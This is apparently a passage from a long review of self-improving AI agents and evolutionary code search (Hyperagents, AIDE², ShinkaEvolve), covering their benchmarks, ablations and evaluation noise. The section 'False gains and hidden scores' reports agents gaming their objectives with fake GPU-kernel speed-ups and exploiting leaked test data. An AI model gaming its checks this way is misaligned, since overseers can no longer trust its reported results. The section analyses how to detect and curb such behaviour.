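The researchers ran each method five times and report medians. On Polyglot, the coding benchmark that the DGM had used, the score on the full set of tasks rose from 0.084 to 0.267. The original DGM's score had risen from 0.142 to 0.307. The gains are similar, so replacing the handwritten diagnosis step with an editable meta agent did little harm, even though people had designed that step for coding.

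Two other tasks tested whether the method works outside coding. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the robot task, the agent writes a reward function, which is code that scores the movements of a simulated four-legged robot. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to earn a high score, which changes the robot's controller but not the language model's weights. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a reward function for a new goal, raising the robot's torso as high as possible.

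Each run optimised both tasks together for 100 iterations. Claude 4.5 Sonnet made the edits and wrote the reward functions, while GPT-4o reviewed the papers. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
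| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Full Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Handcrafted solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review exaggerates the improvement, because the initial agent scored zero for giving answers in a format that the scoring program did not expect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain came from learning that format. A coin flip would be right about half the time, so 0.5 is a fairer starting point. The handcrafted reviewer's score of 0.630 also lies within the evolved agents' confidence interval.

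The same problem affects the comparisons with the reduced versions. An agent that gives valid answers to 100 yes-or-no questions will almost certainly get some right, so a median of exactly zero suggests that most of those runs never fixed the format. The paper-review result shows that the full system is much better at fixing the format, but it is weaker evidence of how well the system improves an agent that already works.

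The robot task gives better evidence. The obvious reward function for the final test rewards height directly, and the robot learns to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The full system almost always produced agents whose reward functions made the robot jump. These agents had been selected only on walking, so they had learned something general about writing reward functions. For example, they had built a list of the simulator's valid variables and constraints, which prevented compilation errors.

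The full system's lead over the hand-customised DGM was not statistically significant on either task. With only five pairs of runs, the researchers' test can reach the usual threshold only if all five favour the same method, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Even a tie would be useful, because the hyperagents worked without the hand-customisation that the DGM needed.

The version without an archive, like the newest-only version of the DGM, also had almost no selection. Zhang and colleagues take its poor results as evidence that stored stepping stones are necessary, but the lack of selection could also explain them. A version that kept only the best agent so far, as in the DGM's ablations, would have separated the effect of the archive from the effect of selection.

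### Measuring the ability to improve

A high task score doesn't reveal whether the meta agent has become better at making improvements. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. They take a meta agent M and a starting task agent A, let M generate up to k new task agents from A and its descendants, and calculate

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A

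A separate validation set determines which new agent is best. M cannot change during the test, so the result measures the ability it already had. Comparisons are fair only at the same k and from the same starting point, because more attempts give more chances of a high score and progress is usually harder near the top of the scale.

The test used a field that had played no part in the earlier runs, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent had to choose one of four grades, and the researchers compared its choices with those of human experts. From each earlier run on paper review and the robot task, they transferred one hyperagent. They chose agents whose descendants had improved quickly, according to the growth score

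G = average over descendants of (descendant's score − agent's score) × 0.6^d

where d is the number of generations between the two. Suppose an agent scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.45, and a grandchild scores 0.70. Then G is (0.060 − 0.030 + 0.072)/3, or 0.034. This criterion looks for good ancestors directly, whereas the rule for choosing parents during the search looks only at an agent's own score and number of children.

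The researchers then separated the two halves of each transferred program. They removed all the edits to one half from the program's history of code changes, which returned that half to its original state. Each version had 50 iterations.

| What was transferred | Results of the five runs (imp@50) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
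| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is strong evidence that the meta agents had improved in a way that carried over to a new field. All five transferred meta agents succeeded, and nearly all of the benefit came from them. Agents from the hand-customised DGM had a median imp@50 of zero in the same field, so the customisation that had helped them earlier didn't transfer.

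The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the initial grader also scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. Much of the 0.62 probably reflects the underlying model's existing ability to grade mathematics, which became visible once the format was right. The transferred meta agents were evidently much better at finding and fixing the format fault, but it is less clear that they were better at the harder improvements that follow.

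Their code shows some of what had changed. Some had written a tool that recorded scores across generations and calculated whether recent results were better than older ones. Others kept written notes. According to the notes from one run, generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and a later change overcorrected, so that the agent accepted 94% of papers. The notes also included a proposal for clearer rejection criteria. The original meta agent could read past results too, but these versions also inherited their ancestors' interpretations of them.

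A further experiment avoided the formatting problem by starting from a human-designed grader that already worked well. After 200 iterations with a transferred meta agent, accuracy rose modestly, from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test set and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes tasks from the search.

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that evolves both an agent's skills and the procedure for improving them, with one frozen model in every role. The system beat single-level evolution on three benchmarks. It scored 23.54, 16.09 and 1.92 points higher than the unaided model, but these gains combine the effects of both levels, so they don't measure how much evolving the procedure added.

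### AIDE²: an agent that rewrites a research agent

In July 2026, Weco published AIDE², which applies the idea to automated research. Zhengyao Jiang, Weco's chief executive, writes in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* that the company's earlier agent, AIDE, treats machine-learning engineering as a tree search over programs. AIDE writes a program, runs it, and uses the result to decide what to refine next.

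AIDE² adds an outer loop in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites the code of an inner research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), another software company's summary of Weco's report. The inner agent then works on varied tasks with a fixed dollar budget. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best version so far. Over eight days it tried 100 rewrites, rejected about 90% of them, and produced seven successively better versions.

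Noqta describes three main changes in AIDE85, one of the two strongest versions:

- **Search:** It treats each draft program and its revisions as a separate option with an uncertain payoff. It concentrates on promising lines and starts a new branch when progress stalls.
- **Prompts:** It gives the model only the information needed for each operation, which makes prompts 16 times shorter. It spends the savings on more search steps.
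- **Checks:** It warns the model against overfitting, blocks certain outputs and discards statistical outliers.

The outer agent also tested evolutionary methods with separate islands, which AlphaEvolve uses, but rejected them because they did worse on a fixed budget.

Weco compared the evolved agents with the version of AIDE that its engineers had refined over two years. Noqta reports that the two leading evolved agents, AIDE85 and AIDE47, both beat that version on three benchmarks that the search had not used: machine-learning engineering, competitive programming and weather forecasting. On the machine-learning engineering benchmark, AIDE47 scored 0.053 higher (p = 0.0024) and AIDE85 scored 0.042 higher (p = 0.0041), but Noqta doesn't make clear whether these gains are over the human-tuned agent or the version the search started from.

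The scores are good evidence because they come from new benchmarks, but the comparison between eight days and two years is less reliable. Weco's engineers were maintaining a commercial product, so they probably cared about more than benchmark scores. The evolved code contains unused parts and is harder for people to maintain. The results are also Weco's own, and nobody had fully replicated them independently by late November, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese article on self-improvement research.

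### False gains and hidden scores

Early versions of the inner agent often achieved false speed-ups when writing GPU kernels. Noqta reports objective-hacking rates of 63% for the starting agent, 42% for the human-tuned agent and 34% for AIDE85 on KernelBench, a set of kernel tasks not used in the search.

Weco had not told the outer agent to reduce cheating. Each task had a public score, which the inner agent could see and try to raise, and a private score, which determined whether the agent's code survived. An agent that raised only the public score through a trick wasted its budget, so selection favoured versions with better checks. Selection made the agent's behaviour more honest because of how people had designed the evaluator.

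A hidden score doesn't protect against a trick that raises both scores, and a rate of 34% is still high. Noqta also reports that the system once found a bug in its evaluation code and fixed it instead of exploiting it. That was the right choice, but a system that can fix its evaluation code may also be able to weaken it.

Restricting an agent's access to test data can prevent objective hacking better than relying on selection. AI Engineer (2026), a summary of a talk by Jiang, describes a search in which a loosely designed interface leaked test data to the agent in 13 ways. A stricter interface reduced objective hacking to zero.

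### What "Level 1" means

Weco claims that AIDE² has reached Level 1 on a scale of its own. iCompaas' *RSI Lab*, a guide to self-improving systems, quotes the definitions, which amount to the following:

| Level | Weco's name | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delegation | The system runs the whole research loop but improves itself more slowly than people would |
| 1 | Net positive | It improves itself more efficiently than people improving the same system by hand |
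| 2 | Ignition | New versions are better at making improvements than their predecessors on the same budget |
| 3 | Inflection | Gains grow over time even though the effort stays fixed |

Level 1 also requires a fair comparison with humans, sustained improvement over many steps, success on several benchmarks and fixed budgets. It doesn't require the improver itself to improve. In the main AIDE² run, the outer agent stayed the same, as the meta agent did in ADAS. Weco rates Hyperagents as probably Level 0, although that system edits its own improver. The lower levels of the scale measure usefulness compared with human engineers, and recursion is measured only from Level 2 upwards.

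Weco calls AIDE² the first evidence of recursive self-improvement. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) had already described an outer research loop that reads an inner loop's code and writes new search mechanisms for it. Weco's claim to be first therefore depends on its stricter standard, particularly the comparison with human tuning.

### Whether the gains compound

Weng traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to a 2008 description of a feedback loop in which an AI uses its intelligence to improve the machinery that produces that intelligence. For the gains to compound, each round has to make the next one more productive. Hyperagents and AIDE² both tested for something like this, with similar results.

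When Weco replaced the outer agent with AIDE47, the search converged in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the final agents were not significantly better. Zhang and colleagues ran the full Hyperagents system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations. It reached 0.640 starting from transferred hyperagents and 0.610 starting from the initial agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred agents had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations with their meta agents frozen, so the longer run, in which the meta agent could keep improving itself, added only about 0.01.

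A simple model shows how an improver can get better without the gains compounding. Suppose the weights, the evaluator and the budget together put a ceiling on the score, and each step closes a fraction r of the remaining gap. After n steps, the fraction of the gap left is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 5.6%, the search closes 90% of the gap in 40 steps. If a better improver raises r to 10.9%, the search needs only 20 steps. After 100 steps, both searches have closed more than 99% of the gap, so their results are almost the same. The better improver saves time and money, but the gain per step still shrinks. For gains to grow, r would have to rise fast enough to make up for the shrinking gap, or the ceiling would have to rise.

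Fixed weights limit what a scaffold can achieve, but a larger budget or better tools can raise that limit. Savings can have the same effect as a larger budget. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) reports that an automated search for better scaffolds cut the cost of running coding agents by about a third with comparable performance, so the same money would pay for about 1.5 times as many runs. But each further saving is likely to be harder to find, so savings alone are unlikely to produce accelerating progress.

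The evaluator may limit these systems more than the fixed weights do. Both systems improved against tests that people had built, and the test tasks did not become harder as the agents improved. A researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) argues that if an AI cannot tell whether its own work is good, an open-ended loop may stop after the first round. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating new tasks as agents improve, but a system that sets its own tasks also needs a reliable way to score the answers.

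Neither project has shown compounding gains with a fixed model. Hyperagents provides good evidence that a meta agent can become better at making improvements, although the initial one was so limited that it usually failed to correct an output format. AIDE² provides evidence that automated search can beat human tuning, but its improved agent was only faster at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, and Weco says it does not believe its system is near an intelligence explosion. Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reaches a similar conclusion about existing studies.

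Improvement@k (imp@k) could test more directly whether gains compound. Researchers could freeze meta agents from many successive generations and give each one the same starting task agent, unfamiliar task and budget. If gains compound, imp@k should rise by a growing amount with each generation. The Hyperagents experiment compared only initial meta agents with evolved ones, so it cannot show whether progress between them was speeding up or levelling off.

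## Do simple baselines do as well as evolution?

Most of the experiments so far compare an evolutionary system with its starting point or with a reduced version of itself. In February 2026, Gideoni and colleagues compared such systems with two much simpler searches on the same kind of budget. At least one simple search did about as well as the evolutionary system or better in each of the four kinds of task they used: mathematical bounds, agent scaffolds, machine-learning competitions and programming contests.

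### ShinkaEvolve and the two baselines

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the main evolutionary system in the comparison was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program from Sakana AI with a similar design. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe an archive divided into islands, from which the system draws a parent and a few other programs for inspiration. Within an island, it weights parents almost as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but compares each score with the island's median instead of a fixed 0.5. If a new program is too similar to an existing one, ShinkaEvolve asks a model whether the difference is meaningful. It also tracks which language models produce the best improvements and calls those more often.

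Lange and colleagues used the circle-packing problem to compare rules for choosing the parent, the program to edit next. Always editing the initial program, with no feedback, worked worst. Always editing the best program so far gave fast early gains and then stalled, while choosing parents by a weighted random draw kept producing improvements. This is evidence that cumulative selection helps, which makes the later results more surprising.

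Gideoni and colleagues' first baseline, independent sampling, sends the same prompt to a model many times, runs every program the model returns, and keeps the best one.

The second is sequential conditioned sampling. For the mathematical problems, it begins with 20 independent programs. To generate each program in a later generation, it picks three programs at random from those in the previous generation that ran without errors, and adds them and their scores to the prompt. After ten generations, it starts over.

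Conditioned sampling keeps inheritance, because the model can copy and improve what it finds in earlier programs, but it doesn't select by score until the end, when it returns the best program from any generation. Until then, a poor program that runs is as likely to become a parent as an excellent one. Some weak selection remains, because programs that crash leave no descendants, and the model is shown the three scores and may copy more from the best program. Otherwise, the selection term in Price's equation is close to zero, so any improvement between generations has to come from the model's edits.

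### Nine mathematical bounds

The first test used nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 generations. The table includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, although its budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

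| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Conditioned samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
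| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. The baselines were also faster because they can run many programs in parallel. They took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

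All three methods tied on two of these problems. On the other seven, conditioned sampling won four and ShinkaEvolve won three, which is no better than a coin flip. Independent sampling won only two of the seven. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of the cost. The results therefore show no clear advantage for ShinkaEvolve, but they don't show that it is worse than conditioned sampling.

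Evolution most clearly beat the simple baselines on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both baselines stopped at 438, far below the previous record. Gideoni and colleagues had designed conditioned sampling with problems like this in mind, because models tend to list the spheres' positions directly instead of extending known arrangements, but it did no better than independent sampling.

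This shows that a $20 search cannot replace everything that went into AlphaEvolve's result. But AlphaEvolve's evolutionary method may not be why it did better, since ShinkaEvolve uses a similar method and reached only 402. AlphaEvolve probably had more money and a better formulation of the problem.

Prompts can also distort comparisons. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and suggests several promising strategies. ShinkaEvolve found its published packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same hints lowered both baselines' results, to 2.626 and 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. If a study gives each method a different prompt, differences in the results may therefore come from the prompts.

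### Reformulating the problem

Reformulating some of these problems helped much more than changing the search. One example is the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, a description of f as a combination of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For a certain class of functions, the product of A(f) and the same distance for the Fourier transform is always at least some positive constant C. Any function in the class gives an upper bound on C, so the task is to find one with a small product.

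The standard approach builds f from Hermite polynomials H:

f(x) = Σ αₙ H₄ₙ(√(2π) x) e^(−πx²)

with n running from 0 to 3. A condition on f(0) removes one degree of freedom, so the search only has to choose three numbers. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3521, which suggests that there was little left to find.

Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors and allowed n up to 7. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as searching with the old one had.

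They also artificially narrowed other problems. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods reached the same sum of radii, 2.514, compared with about 2.64 without that limit.

These tests support the claim that the search space sets the limit on performance. They are less informative about which method searches best, because every competent method will tie when the space is small enough to search exhaustively. An advantage for evolution would have to appear in larger spaces, where no method gets close to the limit.

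### Kaggle competitions and programming contests

For machine learning, Gideoni and colleagues compared the methods on ten competitions from the website Kaggle, giving each method 24 hours on one graphics card. The evolutionary system was AIDE, the agent that Weco later improved with AIDE². Conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE in six competitions, and independent sampling did so in two. Conditioned sampling would have earned at least a silver medal in five competitions, while AIDE and independent sampling would each have done so in three.

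The difference between the two baselines suggests that inheritance is useful on this kind of task. Programs for these competitions almost never ran at first, so both baselines needed an extra step in which the model read the error messages and fixed its code. Even with that step, starting from scratch each time worked worse than reading earlier solutions. Choosing parents by score, as AIDE does, showed no clear further benefit.

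The programming contests came from ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems, such as scheduling or routing, whose best answers are impractical to find. Lange and colleagues had used ShinkaEvolve to improve an earlier agent's programs by about 2.3% on average across ten of these problems. In the new comparison, each method produced 50 programs per problem, and each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten.

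Gideoni and colleagues suggest two reasons: ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits only part of a file, while the baselines write the whole program, and building new programs from earlier ones may commit it to a poor approach. Lange and colleagues had themselves noticed that ShinkaEvolve's programs stayed close to the initial one. A search of only 50 programs also left little time for a long lineage to produce better programs. The result is good evidence against using ShinkaEvolve for short searches of this kind, but weak evidence about searches of thousands of programs.

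### Scaffolds that won by luck

In the remaining test, each method designed a scaffold for the AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. The scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, up to ten times per question. The search used the 2024 questions, with three attempts at each, and the researchers then tested the winner on the 2025 questions. They compared ADAS and ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling, which evaluated 50 scaffolds.

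ShinkaEvolve's winning scaffold used seven model calls. Three "experts" wrote solutions, three reviewers criticised them, and an editor wrote the final answer. Lange and colleagues reported that this scaffold beat majority voting over repeated answers. But on the 2025 questions, majority voting beat all the scaffolds the searches had found.

Scores for the automatically designed scaffolds fell by more than 10 points between 2024 and 2025, while scores for majority voting fell by only about 5. Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the scaffolds ten times and found that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling were effectively equal, since a run of the first had a 49% chance of beating a run of the second.

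The likely explanation is selection on noise. Suppose a search produces 50 scaffolds that are all equally good and scores each one on 90 independent questions, with a 50% chance of success on each. The standard error of a score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 90) = 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points

The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 62%, which is 12 points higher than the 50% it will score on new questions.

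The actual noise is smaller because questions vary in difficulty. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds no randomness to the comparison. If the model had a 90% chance of success on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, the average would still be 50%, but the standard error would be only 3.2 points and the winner's score would be about 7 points too high.

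Gideoni and colleagues' measurements allow a more realistic estimate. For a majority vote over five answers, they calculate that reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 points would take more than 60 attempts at each question. With three attempts, it would therefore be at least 2.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points too high by luck. Harder questions in 2025 probably account for about another 5 points of the drop, since majority voting, which involves no search, fell by that much. Luck and harder questions could explain most of the drop.

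Noise also weakens selection during a search. In animal breeding, the breeder's equation relates the selected parents' advantage S to the improvement R in their offspring:

R = h²S

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores due to real differences that offspring inherit. Suppose the scaffolds' true abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 2.2. Then h² is at most 4/(4 + 4.84), or 0.45, so more than half of the parents' apparent advantage disappears in the next generation. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, about seven eighths of the advantage would disappear. An evolutionary search may then do no better than a random one, even with a sensible rule for choosing parents.

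### Where to spend the evaluations

Giving every scaffold enough tests to remove the noise would cost too much. Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cascade, which gives every scaffold a short test and only the best ones a longer test. Giving the longer test to the top 20% costs about half as much as giving it to every scaffold. With the cascade, independent sampling found a scaffold that still performed well on the 2025 questions and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

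They also recommend comparing whole distributions of results, because an average can mislead. Suppose one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the other time. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine comparisons out of ten. Their "probability of dominance" is the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of every rival.

In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (October 2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues separated evaluation used to guide the search from evaluation used to choose the final winner. They tested scaffolds for answering questions, checking claims and following instructions, using the evolutionary systems ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve. Each run made 80 proposals and had 300 tasks available for scoring them.

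Their method, EvalAlloc, tests the first ten scaffolds on all 300 tasks and picks the 54 with the most varied results. Every later scaffold attempts these 54 and six others, and a statistical model estimates its score on the rest. After the search, EvalAlloc tests the candidates on progressively more tasks, dropping the weaker ones at each stage, until the last few have attempted all 300.

Giving the scaffolds the same tasks makes comparisons more precise. If scaffolds a and b both attempt k tasks, the variance of the difference in their scores is

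(σₐ² + σ_b² − 2σₐ_b)/k

where σₐ² and σ_b² are the variances of their results across tasks and σₐ_b is the covariance between them. Suppose the variances are equal and the correlation is 0.8. Using the same tasks then cuts the variance of the difference to a fifth, as much as using five times as many separate tasks would. This helps most with evolved scaffolds, because relatives tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

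The table gives average test scores in percent across four benchmarks, with three runs of each method per benchmark.

| Use of evaluations | ShinkaEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| None; returns the last working scaffold | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| None during the search, then a careful final choice | 67.8 | 64.0 |
| Every scaffold on all 300 tasks | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8 | 72.3 |

EvalAlloc used about half as many evaluations as full testing. Its lead of 1 to 1.5 points is small compared with the variation between runs, so the reduction in evaluations is better established than the improvement in quality.

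The second row is more useful for judging evolution, because those searches built on earlier scaffolds without using their scores. With ShinkaEvolve, such a search came within 2 points of one that scored every candidate fully, when the final scaffold was chosen carefully. With AdaEvolve, the gap was 7 points, mostly because of a 21-point gap on one benchmark, HoVer. The gap on the other three benchmarks averaged about 2 points.

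Using scores to guide the search therefore helped, but on most benchmarks choosing a good candidate at the end recovered most of the benefit. Withholding the scores also hides them from the model that writes the edits, so part of the gap may come from less informed editing rather than from the lack of selection.

### Whether larger budgets would favour evolution

Gideoni and colleagues' results may not hold for budgets much larger than $20, because independent sampling gives diminishing returns. If program scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 2,000 programs would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. Spending 100 times as much to sample 200,000 would raise that to only about 4.5. Evolution can do better if improvements keep accumulating, because each selected parent shifts the distribution from which the next programs come.

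AlphaEvolve's ablations and its 15-mutation path to a better matrix multiplication method fit this argument. Gideoni and colleagues reply that their budgets were at least as large as usual for their tasks, and that ShinkaEvolve's own circle-packing run cost only about $12. This answers the charge that they treated ShinkaEvolve unfairly, especially since one of ShinkaEvolve's designers helped with the runs. It doesn't rule out that evolution has an advantage in much larger searches.

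*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best experimental evidence for evolution. Its open-source system, CodeEvolve, combines islands and an archive with two kinds of edit. One refines a high-scoring program using its recent ancestors as context, and the other writes a new prompt to encourage a different approach. The paper compares the full system with a simpler evolutionary search and with a version that always started from the initial program and prompt.

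The full system produced the best program on every problem tested and had the highest average on most of them. For packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's published result. With 26 circles, the simpler evolutionary search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match it. Each version was run three times, which makes these results more reliable than a single comparison.

But the version without evolution removes both inheritance and selection. It never shows the model an earlier attempt, so it resembles independent sampling. Assumpção and colleagues did not test a search that builds on randomly chosen earlier programs, which might have closed much of the gap, as conditioned sampling did on Kaggle.

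Their records of individual edits give a better reason to expect selection to matter in a long search. On the 32-circle problem, refining edits improved 74% of the weakest quarter of parents but only 13% of the strongest quarter. On the second autocorrelation inequality, the figures were 64% and 12%. Most edits help early in a search, so selection adds little. Later, most edits to a good program fail to improve it, and without selection nothing stops a lineage from getting worse again. This could explain why evolution looks unnecessary in short searches but more useful in long ones.

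Between 86% and 94% of CodeEvolve's edits replaced at least four fifths of the parent program's editable code, so it is also unclear how much its programs inherit. The replacement may repeat much of the original, but such edits are closer to writing a new program after reading an old one than to making a small mutation. Evolution of this kind differs little from sampling new programs conditioned on earlier ones.

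Results with one model may not carry over to another. ShinkaEvolve's best result in three attempts at the 26-circle problem was 2.616 with the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-30B, while independent sampling had reached 2.632 with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. CodeEvolve's three best scores on the second autocorrelation inequality ranged from 88% to 94% of AlphaEvolve's published result. That spread is larger than the gap between ShinkaEvolve and conditioned sampling on the same problem, so a single run per problem is a weak basis for ranking methods.

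### Proofs that are either complete or not

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tested simple and evolutionary agents with larger budgets. The agents wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every logical step. An unfinished proof can contain placeholders for missing steps, but only a proof without placeholders counts as a solution.

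Such an evaluator gives no credit for partial progress, so it cannot guide cumulative selection. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper model rank unfinished proofs, seven at a time, by how promising they looked. They turned the rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess, and used them to choose parents. The full system could also use AlphaProof to fill in missing steps.

The full system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, at a few hundred dollars each. Two of these problems had been open for 56 years. The researchers then tried a basic agent on the same nine problems. It ran several provers that shared nothing with each other. Each prover edited its own proof, read the compiler's errors and continued from where it had stopped.

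The basic agent solved all nine problems in the test. The full system cost a half to a fifth as much as the basic agent on two hard problems, but about twice as much on the rest. The basic agent's success is more impressive because the test included only problems the full system had already solved, but nobody knows whether the basic agent would have solved the same nine if it had been run on all 353.

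Each prover in the basic agent builds on its own earlier work, sometimes over many sessions, so the result is not evidence for sampling from scratch. The agent has no population and does not select among unfinished proofs. In this respect it resembles conditioned sampling with compiler feedback added.

The results on the two hard problems are evidence that a shared population can help. Adding AlphaProof to the basic agent did not produce the same savings, so they probably came from evolution or from its combination with AlphaProof. But costs varied greatly between runs. The advantage also depended on having many provers, since the full system did worse than the basic agent when it had only one. Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that the database is useful mainly for coordinating provers that work at the same time, and they think its advantage may shrink as models improve.

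Some of the highest-rated failed proofs depended on one unproved step that restated the problem. Others relied on theorems that they presented as known but that did not exist. The compiler kept these proofs from counting as solutions, but selection could still direct money to proofs that only looked promising.

Without a useful partial score, evolution can stall completely. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports a ShinkaEvolve run that tried to raise a proved lower bound of 0.3554 on a mathematical constant. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 103 programs, of which 15 failed and 88 passed with exactly that value, so selection could not favor one working program over another. The edits were cosmetic, and none attempted a new proof structure.

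### Agents designed without looking back

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), by El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, tests inheritance more directly. The researchers used the ADAS method to design agents, but varied which earlier designs the meta agent could see. In one version it saw every earlier agent, as in ADAS. In another it saw only the seven initial hand-designed agents, so each new design was independent of the others. In the third it saw the seven highest-scoring agents so far.

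| What the meta agent saw | Best agent during the search | Same agent on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every earlier agent | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the initial seven | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The best seven so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

The scores are averages over four benchmarks and three runs. The best of the initial agents averaged 49.0 on new questions. The meta agent did worse when shown all of its earlier designs than when shown none, so a growing record of past attempts can do harm. Selecting only the best seven removed that harm but gave no clear advantage over independent designs. The paper's conclusion that an evolutionary approach improves performance is true compared with ADAS, but on new questions independent design scored slightly higher, by much less than the variation between runs.

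Independent designs were also more varied, and together they solved more of the questions than those from either of the other two versions. Evolution's best 15 agents had a higher average score during the search, 53.1 compared with 51.2 for independent design, but this matters less to someone who will use only one agent.

The designed agents also cost more to run than the initial ones. With the cost of the search included, independent design lowered the cost per correct answer on two benchmarks, but only after about 15,000 questions. In every other case, the search never paid for itself.

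### What would separate selection from sampling

These studies differ in their models, prompts, edit formats and budgets, so their results cannot simply be added up. A test of cumulative selection would keep all of these the same and change only where new programs come from:

| Version | Parent of each new program | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent edits | always the initial program | many attempts |
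| Random parents | any earlier program that runs | inheritance |
| Best so far | the highest scorer | cumulative selection |
| Full archive | a weighted draw from many programs | a way back to weaker lineages |

None of the studies described here runs all four. Lange and colleagues leave out random parents. Gideoni and colleagues compare random parents with a complete system that differs in several other ways. The Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations don't include independent edits.

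In the versions with inheritance, the model should see the same kind of feedback on each parent. Otherwise, an improvement that came from better feedback could be mistaken for the effect of better selection. Every version should also get the same number of programs and several runs, and its final program should be chosen using fresh tests, so that a lucky score doesn't decide the result.

Experiments should also vary the search budget. If cumulative selection matters, its lead over choosing parents at random should grow as the search gets longer and most edits no longer help. The lead should shrink if the methods differ only in how fast they reach the same limit.

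Large independent samples can help identify results that sampling alone cannot explain. If none of 2,000 independent edits reaches a given score, the chance of reaching it in one attempt is probably below 0.15%. A sample of 100 would then succeed at most 14% of the time. If an evolutionary search reached that score within 100 programs in nine runs out of ten, it would be doing much more than picking the best of many independent attempts. If the same search failed under the same conditions when it chose parents at random, selection would be the best explanation.

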